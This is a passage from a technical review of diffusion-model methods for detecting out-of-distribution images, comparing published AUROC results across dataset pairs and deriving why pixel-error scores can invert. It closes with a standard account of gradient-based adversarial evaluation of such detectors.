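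Their own method, which later papers call DDPM-OOD, uses the whole range of noise levels:

1. Add noise to the input at 100 levels, t = 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000.
2. Denoise each noisy copy step by step until it is a clean image.
3. Measure two distances between each restoration and the input. One is the mean squared pixel error. The other is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which runs both images through an image classifier called AlexNet and compares its internal features.
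4. Convert each of the 200 distances d into a z-score, (d − μ) / s, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of that distance at that noise level on held-out ID images.
5. Average the 200 z-scores to get the OOD score.

Restorations from high noise are far from every input, so without z-scores the high noise levels would dominate the average. Graham and colleagues also tried fitting a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to the 200 distances. Both did worse than the plain average, scoring 0.558 and 0.568 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, compared with 0.685 for the average. Graham and colleagues suspect that the models fit noise in the distances.

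The 100 restorations would take 50,500 network evaluations per image with the standard sampler. A faster sampler that skips nine of every ten steps needs 5,050. Cutting the number of restorations from 100 to 25 lowers AUROC by only 0.006 on average over 15 dataset pairs, but performance drops noticeably below about 13. Restricting the method to low noise levels also lowers AUROC substantially on some pairs. Capping the noise level at t = 200 reduces it from 0.974 to 0.697 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST and from 0.979 to 0.908 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN.

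### Pixel error against perceptual distance

On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the full method reached an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.061 for Glow's likelihood in the same experiments. It scored 0.990 on the reverse pair, so the gain did not come from replacing one bias with another, as it did with the complexity correction. On six classes of medical images, such as chest X-rays and head CT scans, its AUROC was at least 0.993 whichever class was in-distribution.

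Nearly all of the improvement on house numbers (SVHN) came from LPIPS. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, LPIPS alone had an AUROC of 0.985. Pixel error alone scored 0.402, worse than guessing, even with many denoising steps and 100 noise levels. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, pixel error scored 0.703 and LPIPS scored 0.505, about chance. Averaging the two gave a usable score on most pairs, but neither is reliable alone.

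The successful score compares the diffusion model's input and output using features from AlexNet, which was trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, a far broader collection than CIFAR-10. The score therefore uses information about images from outside the ID data, as do the likelihoods computed on encoder features, even though the diffusion model itself was trained only on ID data.

Partial-noise reconstruction scores still detect some shifts poorly. CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down scored 0.632 against the originals, and mirrored ones scored 0.505. The failure on mirrored images is unsurprising, because a mirrored photograph of a horse is still a plausible photograph of a horse.

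### A re-implementation that got 0.390

Heng and colleagues re-implemented DDPM-OOD from open-source code and measured an AUROC of only 0.390 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. They used fewer network evaluations than the original, 350 per image, but that can't explain the gap, because Graham and colleagues still got 0.966 with seven restorations and 343 evaluations. Other groups' figures are also close to the original. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) got 0.973 in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) report 0.944 in *DUO*, where they also list the method at 350 evaluations.

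The next table compares results on the six pairs that three of the papers share. The first three columns of figures are for Graham and colleagues' own variants.

| ID vs OOD | Both distances | Pixel error only | LPIPS only | Heng and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.979 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.390 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.685 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.659 | 0.642 |
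| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.795 | 0.922 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 1.000 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 0.636 | 0.992 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.986 | 0.996 |

Heng and colleagues' figures differ from the pixel-only column by 0.05 on average, and from the full method by 0.20. This suggests that LPIPS was missing from their version or had little effect. However, they describe DDPM-OOD as a test of perceptual quality, so they knew that LPIPS was part of the method. They say only that they used official code and checkpoints where possible, and they do not discuss the discrepancy, so its cause is unresolved. The low figure in comparison tables is better treated as evidence about pixel error than about the published method.

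### Why pixel error can favour the wrong images

Javid and colleagues explain the inversion by splitting the gap between OOD and ID errors into two parts. Let p be the ID distribution and q the OOD distribution. At a given noise level, the denoiser with the least squared error on ID data returns D_p(x_t), the average of the clean images that could have produced x_t, weighted by their probability under p given x_t. Its expected error on ID images, V_p, is the spread of those clean images around their average.

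Let D_q be the corresponding ideal denoiser for OOD data, with error V_q. The detector does not have this denoiser, but it is useful for the analysis. For an OOD image x, the error of the ID denoiser is

x − D_p = (x − D_q) + (D_q − D_p)

Given x_t, the first bracket averages to zero, because D_q is itself the average of the possible x. Squaring both sides and averaging therefore leaves no cross term, and the OOD error is V_q + E‖D_q − D_p‖². Subtracting the ID error gives the reconstruction gap:

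gap = (V_q − V_p) + E‖D_q − D_p‖²

The gap is the average OOD error minus the average ID error, and it must be positive for a reconstruction score to work. It is the sum of two terms. The first, the denoisability gap, compares how hard the two kinds of image are to restore when each has its own ideal denoiser, and it is negative when OOD images are easier. The second is the extra error from using the ID denoiser on OOD images, and it can't be negative. Javid and colleagues call it the score mismatch, because it also equals (β_t⁴ / α_t²) times the average squared difference between the gradients of the two noisy log-densities. When OOD images are easy enough to restore, the first term outweighs the second and the ranking inverts.

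This has the same form as the likelihood identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem used, with denoisability in place of entropy and the mismatch in place of the KL divergence.

### A worked example

Suppose the pixels of ID images are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD pixels have the same mean but variance 0.25. The OOD images are then low-contrast versions of the ID images. Suppose also that the noise level is set so that α² = β² = 0.5.

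For a Gaussian with variance 1, the ideal ID denoiser is D_p(x_t) = α x_t. Substituting x_t = αx + βn gives the error on one pixel:

x − α(αx + βn) = β² x − αβ n

The noise n has mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected squared error is

β⁴ x² + α² β² = 0.25 x² + 0.25

The average of x² is 1 for ID pixels and 0.25 for OOD pixels, so the ID error is 0.5 and the OOD error is 0.3125, a gap of −0.1875. Averaged over an image of 3,072 such pixels, the error would vary very little, so the AUROC would be practically 0.

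The two terms of the decomposition account for this gap exactly. The spread V of the possible clean values is σ²β² / (α²σ² + β²) for a Gaussian with variance σ². This gives V_p = 0.5 and V_q = 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2, so the denoisability gap is −0.3. The ideal OOD denoiser is D_q(x_t) = 0.4 α x_t, which differs from D_p by 0.6 α x_t. Noisy OOD pixels have variance 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.625, so the mismatch is 0.36 × 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.1125. The sum is −0.3 + 0.1125 = −0.1875, which is negative because the extra error from using the ID denoiser on OOD pixels is too small to offset the denoisability gap.

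The OOD images are easy because they have lower contrast. Javid and colleagues show that the gap can't be negative if the OOD distribution is a rotated copy of the ID one, with the same total variance.

The decomposition covers a single call to the denoiser, but DDPM-OOD denoises in many steps with a fast sampler that approximately follows the probability-flow ODE. In the example, noisy ID pixels have variance 1 at every noise level, so the ODE has zero velocity and the restoration is x_t itself. The expected error becomes (1 − α)² x² + β², which is 0.586 for ID pixels and 0.521 for OOD pixels. Denoising in many steps therefore shrinks the gap to −0.064, but OOD pixels still have the lower error.

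Dividing each error by the variance of its own input would reverse the sign, giving 0.5 for ID and 1.25 for OOD in the one-step case. This may partly explain why LPIPS works on house numbers. It scales the feature vector at each image position to unit length before comparing, so a faint image does not get a small distance just for being faint. The same scaling could make LPIPS worse when the ID images are the plain ones, and LPIPS alone was weaker than pixel error on both pairs with SVHN as the ID set.

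### What trained denoisers do

Javid and colleagues checked the explanation on real images by comparing the CIFAR-10 denoiser with their SVHN denoiser, which a CIFAR-10 detector would not normally use. The SVHN denoiser restored house numbers more accurately than the CIFAR-10 denoiser restored photographs, so the denoisability gap was negative. It was also negative with CIFAR-100 as the ID set. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the denoisability gap, depending on the dataset and noise level. The estimated denoisability gap and mismatch added up to within 8.3% of the observed gap, although neither denoiser is perfect.

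The resulting score was worse than Graham and colleagues' pixel-only variant. One-step pixel error at five noise levels of t = 150 or lower had an AUROC of 0.148 with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set, and 0.122 with CIFAR-100 as the ID set instead. With SVHN as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the AUROC was 0.993. Each test used 500 ID and 500 OOD images. Javid and colleagues' detector, DUO, therefore adds a second score that measures how strongly the denoiser's internal features respond to small changes in the input.

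Estimation error probably accounts for part of the inversion at low noise. If the true CIFAR-10 distribution could never produce a house number, a perfect denoiser given a house number with very little noise would replace it with the nearest possible CIFAR-10 photograph. As the noise decreased, the pixel error on house numbers would stay large while the error on photographs shrank to zero. Trained denoisers instead remove speckle from almost any image, because they have learned how edges and smooth regions look in general.

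With more noise, the score can fail even if the denoiser is perfect. In another of Javid and colleagues' examples, the ID data lie on two parallel sheets a distance w apart, and the OOD data lie on the plane halfway between. When the noise is large compared with w, a noisy point carries almost no information about which sheet it came from, so the denoiser returns the midpoint. In the direction between the sheets, ID points then have an error of w/2, while OOD points start at the midpoint and have almost none. With little noise, OOD points correctly get the larger error. At the maximum noise level, the ideal denoiser returns the average training image for every input, so the pixel error only measures how far the input is from that average.

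### Masks and repeated projections

LMD ("lift, map, detect"), published by Zhenzhen Liu and colleagues in 2023, removes information with a mask instead of noise. It hides part of the image, has a diffusion model trained on ID data fill in the missing part, and measures how far the result is from the original. The model receives no information from the hidden pixels, so one trained on photographs has to fill the gap in an image of a house number with whatever is plausible given its training data.

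Published results for LMD vary almost as much as those for DDPM-OOD. Heng and colleagues measured 0.992 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.557 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, while Javid and colleagues report 0.821 and 0.834. Both found it well above chance on SVHN, but with 256×256 human faces as the ID set, it scored 0.485 against animal faces and 0.552 against microscope images. LMD is also slow because it repeats the inpainting several times. Javid and colleagues report 10,000 network evaluations and 191 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 350 evaluations and 3.6 seconds for DDPM-OOD.

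Projection Regret, a 2023 method by Sungik Choi and colleagues, aims to reduce the background's influence on the score. If most of an image is background, a perceptual distance may mostly reflect how well the model restored the background, even when the object in the foreground is strange. The method restores the image and measures the distance between the original and the restoration. It then restores that restoration, measures the distance between the two restorations, and subtracts this second distance from the first. The background contributes to both distances, so its effect largely cancels, while an unfamiliar object should change more in the first round than in the second. Each restoration uses a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that can turn a noisy image into a clean one in a single step. Neither Heng and colleagues nor Javid and colleagues included Projection Regret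 in their comparisons, so its results can't be compared with the figures above.

### Where restoration still fails

A good result on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN does not carry over to every plain OOD set. In Yang and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, DDPM-OOD scored only 0.359 on Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets) and 0.682 on LSUN (scenes). It averaged 0.782 over seven OOD sets, below the 0.906 of a much older VAE-based method.

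SVHN becomes a problem again when the ID set is broader. Javid and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.208 for DDPM-OOD with 64×64 ImageNet as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set, while LMD scored 0.901 on the same pair. A model trained on a thousand varied categories may have learned enough about edges, lettering and flat colour to restore a house number well, even when judged by a perceptual metric, which could explain the low score. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the result rules out any general claim that partial noising with LPIPS avoids the SVHN failure.

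Closely related datasets are hard to tell apart for a different reason. The model restores images from both well. In the same comparison, with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, DDPM-OOD scores 0.462 and LMD scores 0.569.

Simple image statistics can also detect some out-of-distribution images about as well as a reconstruction score. In *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, Le Bellier and Audebert (2024) used a diffusion model trained on cloud-free satellite images to detect cloudy ones. One-step restoration had an AUROC of 0.851 with pixel error and 0.843 with LPIPS, while average image brightness, which needs no model, had 0.883. At a strict setting, however, the diffusion scores had a false-positive rate of 29%, compared with 42% for brightness.

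Le Bellier and Audebert also tried removing the randomness. To compute their ODEED score, they move an image along the probability-flow ODE to a chosen noise level and back, then measure its distance from the original. This score detected flooded areas better than their other diffusion scores. But both directions use the same network, so an exact solver would return every image unchanged, whether ID or OOD. The score therefore measures only the solver's numerical errors, which are larger where the path bends more sharply.

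Extra information about the input can also make the bottleneck fail. Demircan-Tureyen, Lucka and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models*, studied scans that use only a few X-ray directions, with handwritten digits as the scanned objects. They trained the model on one digit and treated the others as OOD. The detector worked when the X-ray measurements guided the denoising and the score compared those measurements with ones simulated from the restored image. But the measurements sometimes carried so much information that the model restored OOD digits well too. Giving the measurements less weight improved detection in those cases but made it somewhat worse in others.

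### Restoring features instead of pixels

Yang and colleagues respond to these problems by adding noise to image features instead of pixels. They pass the image through an encoder trained on ImageNet and average its activations at five depths, which gives a vector of 720 numbers. A small diffusion network trained on ID vectors then restores a noisy copy of this vector. The OOD score is the negative cosine similarity between the original and restored features, averaged over the five depths. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the method reached an AUROC of 0.989 on SVHN, 0.999 on Omniglot and 0.997 on average over the seven OOD sets. It processed about 1,000 images per second, against 11 for DDPM-OOD.

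The encoder does not explain the whole result. When Yang and colleagues replaced the diffusion network with a plain autoencoder and kept the same features, the AUROC was 0.577 on SVHN and 0.812 on average. Squared error on the features reached 0.973 on SVHN, so it can work when the feature space leaves out the detail that makes house numbers easy to restore. The best noise level was low, between 3 and 10 on a scale of 100. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.939 for the cosine score and 0.839 for squared error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the encoder's features.

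## Do measurements along the denoising path do better?

Path scores do much better than likelihood and pixel error on house numbers, but the improvement is less reliable than first reported, and most path scores still fail on pairs of similar photograph collections. The variational bound and the reconstruction scores compare the denoiser's prediction with a known answer, either the added noise or the original image. A path score instead measures how the denoiser behaves on an input, such as how large its outputs are or how quickly they change, and is used to flag behaviour that is unusual for ID images.

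### Gradient lengths at ten noise levels

The idea is older than most diffusion detectors. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a forerunner of today's diffusion models, a network that estimates the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. Their method, MSMA, starts from the length of that gradient:

‖∇ log p(x)‖ = ‖∇p(x)‖ / p(x)

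The gradient of the log-density is the density's gradient divided by the density, so it should be large for an unlikely input. But it is small for an outlier on a small, flat bump of the density. Mahmood and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional distribution that has a large cluster around 10 and a tiny one around 50. Points at 30, between the clusters, have a large gradient once a little noise blurs the distribution. Points at 50 have one only when the noise is wide enough to merge the two clusters, and at that width the points at 30 start to look normal.

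No single noise level catches both, so MSMA uses ten, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Each image becomes a list of ten gradient lengths. A second, much smaller model learns which lists are common among the training images and gives uncommon lists a high OOD score. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the AUROC was 0.955 with a Gaussian mixture as the second model, 0.967 with a small normalizing flow and 0.991 with the distance to the nearest training lists. On brain scans, with children aged 9 to 11 as the ID set, MSMA detected scans of one-year-olds with an AUROC of 0.999 and scans of six-year-olds with 0.950.

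The second model prevents the SVHN failure because its fitted density flags unusually small values as well as large ones. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plots the size of the denoiser's outputs, which is smaller for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, so a detector that flagged only large values would rank the two sets the wrong way round. The typicality test works the same way but uses one likelihood instead of ten numbers, and both methods miss OOD images whose values are ordinary.

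### DiffPath

MSMA needs a new network for every ID dataset. Heng and colleagues wanted one diffusion model to serve them all. Their method, DiffPath, moves a clean image towards noise along the probability-flow ODE. Each step from noise level t to the next level t′ is

x_t′ / α_t′ = x_t / α_t + (β_t′/α_t′ − β_t/α_t) · n_θ(x_t, t)

The denoiser's output n_θ is thus the direction of travel, and its length is the speed. DiffPath records two quantities over the whole path:

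speed = √( Σ_t ‖n_θ(x_t, t)‖² )

curvature = √( Σ_t ‖Δn_θ / Δt‖² )

where Δn_θ is the change in the output from one step to the next. Computing the curvature needs no extra network evaluations. The detector then fits a smoothed histogram to one of these quantities on ID training images and flags inputs that fall where the histogram is low. To switch to a new ID dataset, an operator runs its training images through the same model and refits the histogram.

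With a model trained only on ImageNet, speed alone gave an AUROC of 0.856 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, and curvature alone gave 0.965. An untrained network averaged 0.501 over the paper's twelve dataset pairs, so the signal comes from training.

The theory only loosely justifies the two quantities. Heng and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two distributions is a weighted sum, along the path, of the squared distance between the outputs of their two ideal denoisers. A detector has only one denoiser, so it cannot compute this distance, and two outputs of the same length can still be far apart. In the paper's own Gaussian example, a distribution centred at a point a travels at a speed proportional to ‖a‖, so distributions centred at a and −a have equal speeds however far apart they are. The practical case for DiffPath rests instead on the observation that a model trained on ImageNet or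 on CelebA also carries images from other datasets to something close to Gaussian noise, although traces of the picture sometimes remain.

### An image and its negative

The problem with a and −a also occurs with real images. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the negative of an image x is −x. Its path is close to a mirror image of the original path, and squaring removes the difference in sign. Curvature alone did no better than chance at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from their negatives, with an AUROC of 0.500.

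Heng and colleagues therefore replaced the squared lengths with sums that can keep the sign:

⟨n⟩_p = Σ_i (n_i)^p, for p = 1, 2, 3

A version of the method that uses six numbers per image fits a Gaussian mixture to three such sums for the output and three for its change. It detected the negatives with an AUROC of 0.994. It also raised the average AUROC over twelve pairs from 0.822 to 0.931 with a CelebA model and from 0.806 to 0.850 with an ImageNet model. But on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN it did worse than curvature alone, scoring 0.910 against 0.956 with the CelebA model and 0.856 against 0.965 with the ImageNet model.

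In the same comparison, MSMA averaged 0.945, slightly better than DiffPath, but it needs a separate network for each ID dataset. Both methods need only 10 network evaluations per image. Taking more steps along the path did not help DiffPath, which averaged 0.929 with 5 steps and 0.910 with 50.

The claim that one shared model works for everything holds only loosely, because performance depends heavily on the training data. The CelebA model's lead over the ImageNet model comes mostly from pairs that include CelebA, its training dataset. A CIFAR-10 model reached 0.939 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN but 0.484 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA.

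### Blur from resizing

The ImageNet model takes 64×64 images. Using it on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA requires enlarging the 32×32 CIFAR-10 photographs, which blurs them, and shrinking the larger CelebA faces, which does not. DiffPath then reached an AUROC of 0.999 by telling blurred images from sharp ones. When Heng and colleagues first shrank the faces to 32×32 and then enlarged both sets in the same way, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

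The same correction lowered the score for CelebA vs CIFAR-10 from 0.998 to 0.807, and the average over all twelve pairs from 0.942 to 0.850. That change is bigger than the gap between many competing methods. The score for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN was unaffected because the images in both datasets have the same original size.

### The spread of possible originals

EigenScore measures how undecided the denoiser is. Its estimate x̂ is an average over the clean images that could have produced x_t, and the posterior covariance describes how widely they spread around that average. For an ideal denoiser, an identity from statistics gives it from the denoiser's derivative:

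Cov[x | x_t] = (β_t² / α_t) · ∂x̂/∂x_t

If a small change to the noisy image greatly changes the estimate of the original, then very different originals are still possible. Shoushtari and colleagues expect this uncertainty to be greater for OOD inputs.

The full covariance of a 32×32 colour image is a matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 entries, so EigenScore computes only its largest eigenvalues, which are the variances along the directions of greatest spread. It nudges x_t by a small amount c in a direction v and in the opposite direction, and uses the difference between the two estimates:

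(∂x̂/∂x_t) v ≈ [ x̂(x_t + c v) − x̂(x_t − c v) ] / 2c

The result becomes the next direction to try. After a few repetitions, with several directions kept at right angles to each other, the procedure settles on the directions of greatest spread. EigenScore adds up the top eigenvalues (three in most of the paper's tests) and averages over repeated noise draws. It then standardises the result at each noise level using ID images and sums across levels. Unlike MSMA and DiffPath, it treats only high values as suspicious. The method takes a lot of computation. Javid and colleagues report 7,000 network evaluations and 9.5 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card.

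The detector relies on the difference between the ID denoiser's errors on OOD data and its errors on ID data, and DUO's decomposition of the reconstruction gap shows that this difference can have either sign. Shoushtari and colleagues argue that the OOD ranking is guaranteed to be correct on average, but they base this on the fact that an ID denoiser makes larger errors on OOD data than an ideal OOD denoiser would, which is a different comparison.

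In the earlier Gaussian example with low-contrast OOD images, the ideal denoiser, x̂ = α x_t, has the same derivative for every input. EigenScore would therefore give every image the same value, and its AUROC would be 0.5. The ranking would no longer be inverted, but the score could not distinguish OOD images from in-distribution ones.

Measuring posterior variance along the path does better when the ID data form separate clusters. In the earlier example with two parallel ID sheets, uncertainty about which sheet an image came from is highest at the midpoint, where the OOD points lie. Javid and colleagues prove that in this example the total posterior variance is higher on average for OOD points at every intermediate noise level. The advantage shrinks to zero as the noise grows, because the noisy image eventually carries no information and the posterior covariance becomes that of the whole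 ID dataset for every input.

In the EigenScore paper, the AUROC averaged 0.869 over twelve dataset pairs, including 0.825 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, 0.683 on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN and 0.991 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10. But no single setting in the paper's ablation tests averaged more than 0.840, and on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA the fixed settings gave between 0.432 and 0.589, compared with 0.700 in the main result. The method uses validation data to tune the number of noise levels and how it averages. If that tuning differed between dataset pairs, it used knowledge of the OOD images that an operator would not have. The number of levels matters particularly for SVHN. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the AUROC fell from 0.778 with five levels to 0.627 with ten.

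### Sensitivity inside the network

DUO, the detector of Javid and colleagues, applies a similar nudge but measures the response at an intermediate layer of the denoiser, because later layers can weaken or cancel a response before it reaches the output. On the SVHN pairs they examined, intermediate layers were clearly more sensitive to house numbers than to ID images on average, while the final output was about equally sensitive to both or less sensitive to house numbers.

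For a noisy image x_t, DUO draws 32 random directions v_j of unit length and computes

r_j = [ φ(x_t + δ v_j) − φ(x_t − δ v_j) ] / 2δ

where φ is the vector of activations at the chosen layer and δ = 0.1. The 32 response vectors form the rows of a matrix R. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of R Rᵀ, so it is high when a few directions produce very strong responses.

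DUO chooses the layer without any OOD images. It rotates the ID images or turns them upside down, and picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals. It then keeps the three noise levels at which the score varies least, relative to its mean, across ordinary ID images. The final OOD score is a weighted average of sensitivity and one-step pixel error, and DUO also sets the weight from ID data.

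On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the AUROC was 0.988 for sensitivity alone, 0.148 for pixel error alone and 0.986 for the combination. Averaged over twelve pairs, the combination did best, with 0.897 against 0.856 for sensitivity and 0.704 for pixel error. But on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, adding pixel error lowered the AUROC from 0.899 to 0.839. The combination's average rose to 0.920 when Javid and colleagues used one extra OOD dataset to help choose the layer and noise levels, instead of relying on ID data alone. DUO takes 197 network evaluations per image, but most of them can run in parallel, so it needs only 0.28 seconds, about as long as DiffPath.

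### Symmetry and curvature

*GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) tests whether transforming an image changes the denoiser's output in the same way. If mirrored images are as common as originals in the training data, for example, mirroring a noisy image should mirror the predicted noise. GEPC flips the image, rotates it or shifts it by one pixel, runs the denoiser and undoes the transformation on the output. It then measures how far the result is from the output for the untransformed image, relative to the output's size. With a CelebA model and 16 evaluations per image, it scored 0.842 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 1.000 on all three pairs with CelebA as the ID set. The method depends on the chosen symmetries, and Rouzoumka and colleagues expect it to do worse on data with a strong orientation.

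SCOPED, a 2025 method by Brett Barkley and colleagues, needs even less computation, with two network evaluations and two derivative calculations that take a similar amount. It compares the squared length of the log-density's gradient with the log-density's curvature, measured as the sum of its second derivatives. Integration by parts shows that, averaged over data drawn from that density, the squared length equals the negative of this sum, so ID data provide a natural reference value.

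### When other groups run the same scores

When Javid and colleagues compared the path scores under one protocol, almost every score did worse on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN than previously reported. The table shows both sets of figures. The earlier figures come from each method's own paper, except for SCOPED's, which Rouzoumka and colleagues list. The average covers the twelve pairs in the later comparison, which are not the same twelve that Heng and colleagues used.

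| Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, earlier | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, later | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, earlier | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, later | Average, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPath (CelebA model) | 0.910 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.554 | 0.784 |
| GEPC | 0.842 | 0.750 | 0.554 | 0.582 | 0.784 |
| SCOPED | 0.814 | 0.658 | 0.477 | 0.553 | 0.756 |
| EigenScore | 0.825 | 0.810 | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.838 |
| DUO | – | 0.986 | – | 0.876 | 0.897 |

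The later DiffPath figures use a different CelebA model from the original, which may explain some of the drop. On SVHN vs CelebA, the score fell from 0.979 to 0.328. The later figures also need some caution because they come from a paper proposing a competing method. Its DiffPath row is identical to the one in the EigenScore paper, which shares an author with DUO, so the two tables are not independent evidence. Both tables also give the plain diffusion likelihood an AUROC of 0.545 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.635 on the reverse pair, whereas Heng and colleagues and Bomatter and colleagues found about 0.1 on the first and at least 0.98 on the second. Nobody has explained the difference, and the other baselines may not have run as intended.

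Taken at face value, the later comparison does not favour path scores over perceptual reconstruction on CIFAR vs SVHN. DDPM-OOD scored 0.944 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, above every path score except DUO, and 0.870 on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, above DUO as well. With 64×64 ImageNet as the ID set, DDPM-OOD failed on SVHN, while DiffPath scored 0.753, EigenScore 0.755 and DUO 0.952. All of these tests use unmodified images.

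### Similar photographs

Near-OOD detection means recognising OOD inputs that resemble the ID data in content and style, such as CIFAR-100 photographs when CIFAR-10 is the ID data. TinyImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 categories. The figures below are from the same comparison by Javid and colleagues.

| ID vs OOD | DDPM-OOD | DiffPath | GEPC | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.554 | 0.582 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
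| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.475 | 0.427 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.634 | 0.899 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet | 0.457 | 0.995 | 0.629 | 0.755 | 0.855 |

Of the scores covered here, only those based on local sensitivity separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 at all well when the model is trained on CIFAR-10, and this is their clearest advantage over reconstruction. They do much worse when the model is trained on CIFAR-100. A model trained on a hundred varied categories may handle cats and trucks as confidently as its own categories, though no one has tested that explanation.

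DiffPath's near-perfect results on TinyImageNet are suspicious given its near-chance results on the CIFAR pairs. TinyImageNet photographs are larger than CIFAR-10 ones, and shrinking them to match can leave traces in fine detail. In the near-OOD test that Heng and colleagues ran with their resizing correction, DiffPath averaged only 0.607 over CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. It scored 0.580 on CIFAR-100, so it must have scored about 0.63 on TinyImageNet. That test used an ImageNet model instead of a CelebA one, so the comparison is not exact, but resizing is a likelier explanation for the 0.993 on TinyImageNet than DiffPath detecting differences in content. MSMA shows the same pattern. Mahmood and colleagues reported an AUROC of 1.000 for CIFAR-10 against shrunken TinyImageNet photographs, while Heng and colleagues measured 0.615 for MSMA against CIFAR-100.

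Detectors built on classifiers remain strong on this task. On the near-OOD test where DiffPath averaged 0.607, a nearest-neighbour method using a classifier's features scored 0.907, though training the classifier requires labelled ID images. With TinyImageNet as the ID set, DiffPath scored 0.845 and the best of four classifier-based methods scored 0.818, but DiffPath's diffusion model had been trained on ImageNet, from which TinyImageNet is drawn.

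## How can an attacker follow gradients through random denoising steps?

An attacker can follow gradients through random denoising by averaging the gradients over several draws of the noise. Most diffusion-based scores add fresh noise to the input, so a gradient computed for one draw is partly wrong for the next. Averaging reduces that error but takes more computing time. The harder problem is computing even one draw's gradient correctly when the model denoises in many steps. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers that use diffusion models as a defence. Much of the robustness that researchers reported for these classifiers in 2022 disappeared once others computed better gradients.

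### Averaging over the noise

Let z stand for all the random numbers in one scoring run. It includes the noise n that the detector adds to the image and, if the denoising is random too, the noise that it adds back at each step. Let s(x, z) be the score from that run. The average score over all possible runs is

S(x) = E_z[ s(x, z) ]

Once z is fixed, nothing random remains. The noisy image x_t = α_t x + β_t n is a linear function of x. A random denoising step has the form

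x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t z_t

where μ_θ is the mean computed from the denoiser's output and σ_t sets how much noise the step adds back. With z_t fixed, the added noise is a constant, so the step is as differentiable as the network itself. Squared pixel error and LPIPS are differentiable as well. Ordinary backpropagation therefore gives the gradient of s(x, z) for any single draw.

The distribution of z does not depend on x, so for a smooth score the gradient can move inside the average:

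∇S(x) = E_z[ ∇s(x, z) ] ≈ (1/K) Σ_k ∇s(x, z_k)

The average over K draws is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average score. This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Combined with PGD, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the input.
2. Draw K independent sets of noise, z_1 to z_K.
3. Run the whole detector once with each set, and backpropagate to get K gradients with respect to the image.
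4. Average the gradients and take one PGD step using the sign of the average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken N steps.
6. Score the final image with fresh noise that the attack has not used.

Testing a perturbation on new noise draws shows whether it works beyond the draws used to find it. Scores that follow the probability-flow ODE without random noise, such as DiffPath, need only one gradient per step.

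EOT follows the gradient of the average score, but a detector that scores each image once raises an alarm when that single noisy score crosses the threshold. Lowering the average usually makes an alarm less likely, but the gradient of the average score is not identical to the gradient of the alarm probability. The difference becomes negligible when the detector itself averages over many draws.

The attack takes N × K × S network evaluations per image, where S is the number of evaluations for one score, plus the backward passes. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used N = 200 and K = 20 on CIFAR-10. For the version of DDPM-OOD that takes 350 evaluations and 3.6 seconds per image, the same settings would require 1.4 million evaluations, or four hours per image, not counting backward passes. A test set of 1,000 images would take one graphics card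 more than five months.

### How many draws an attack needs

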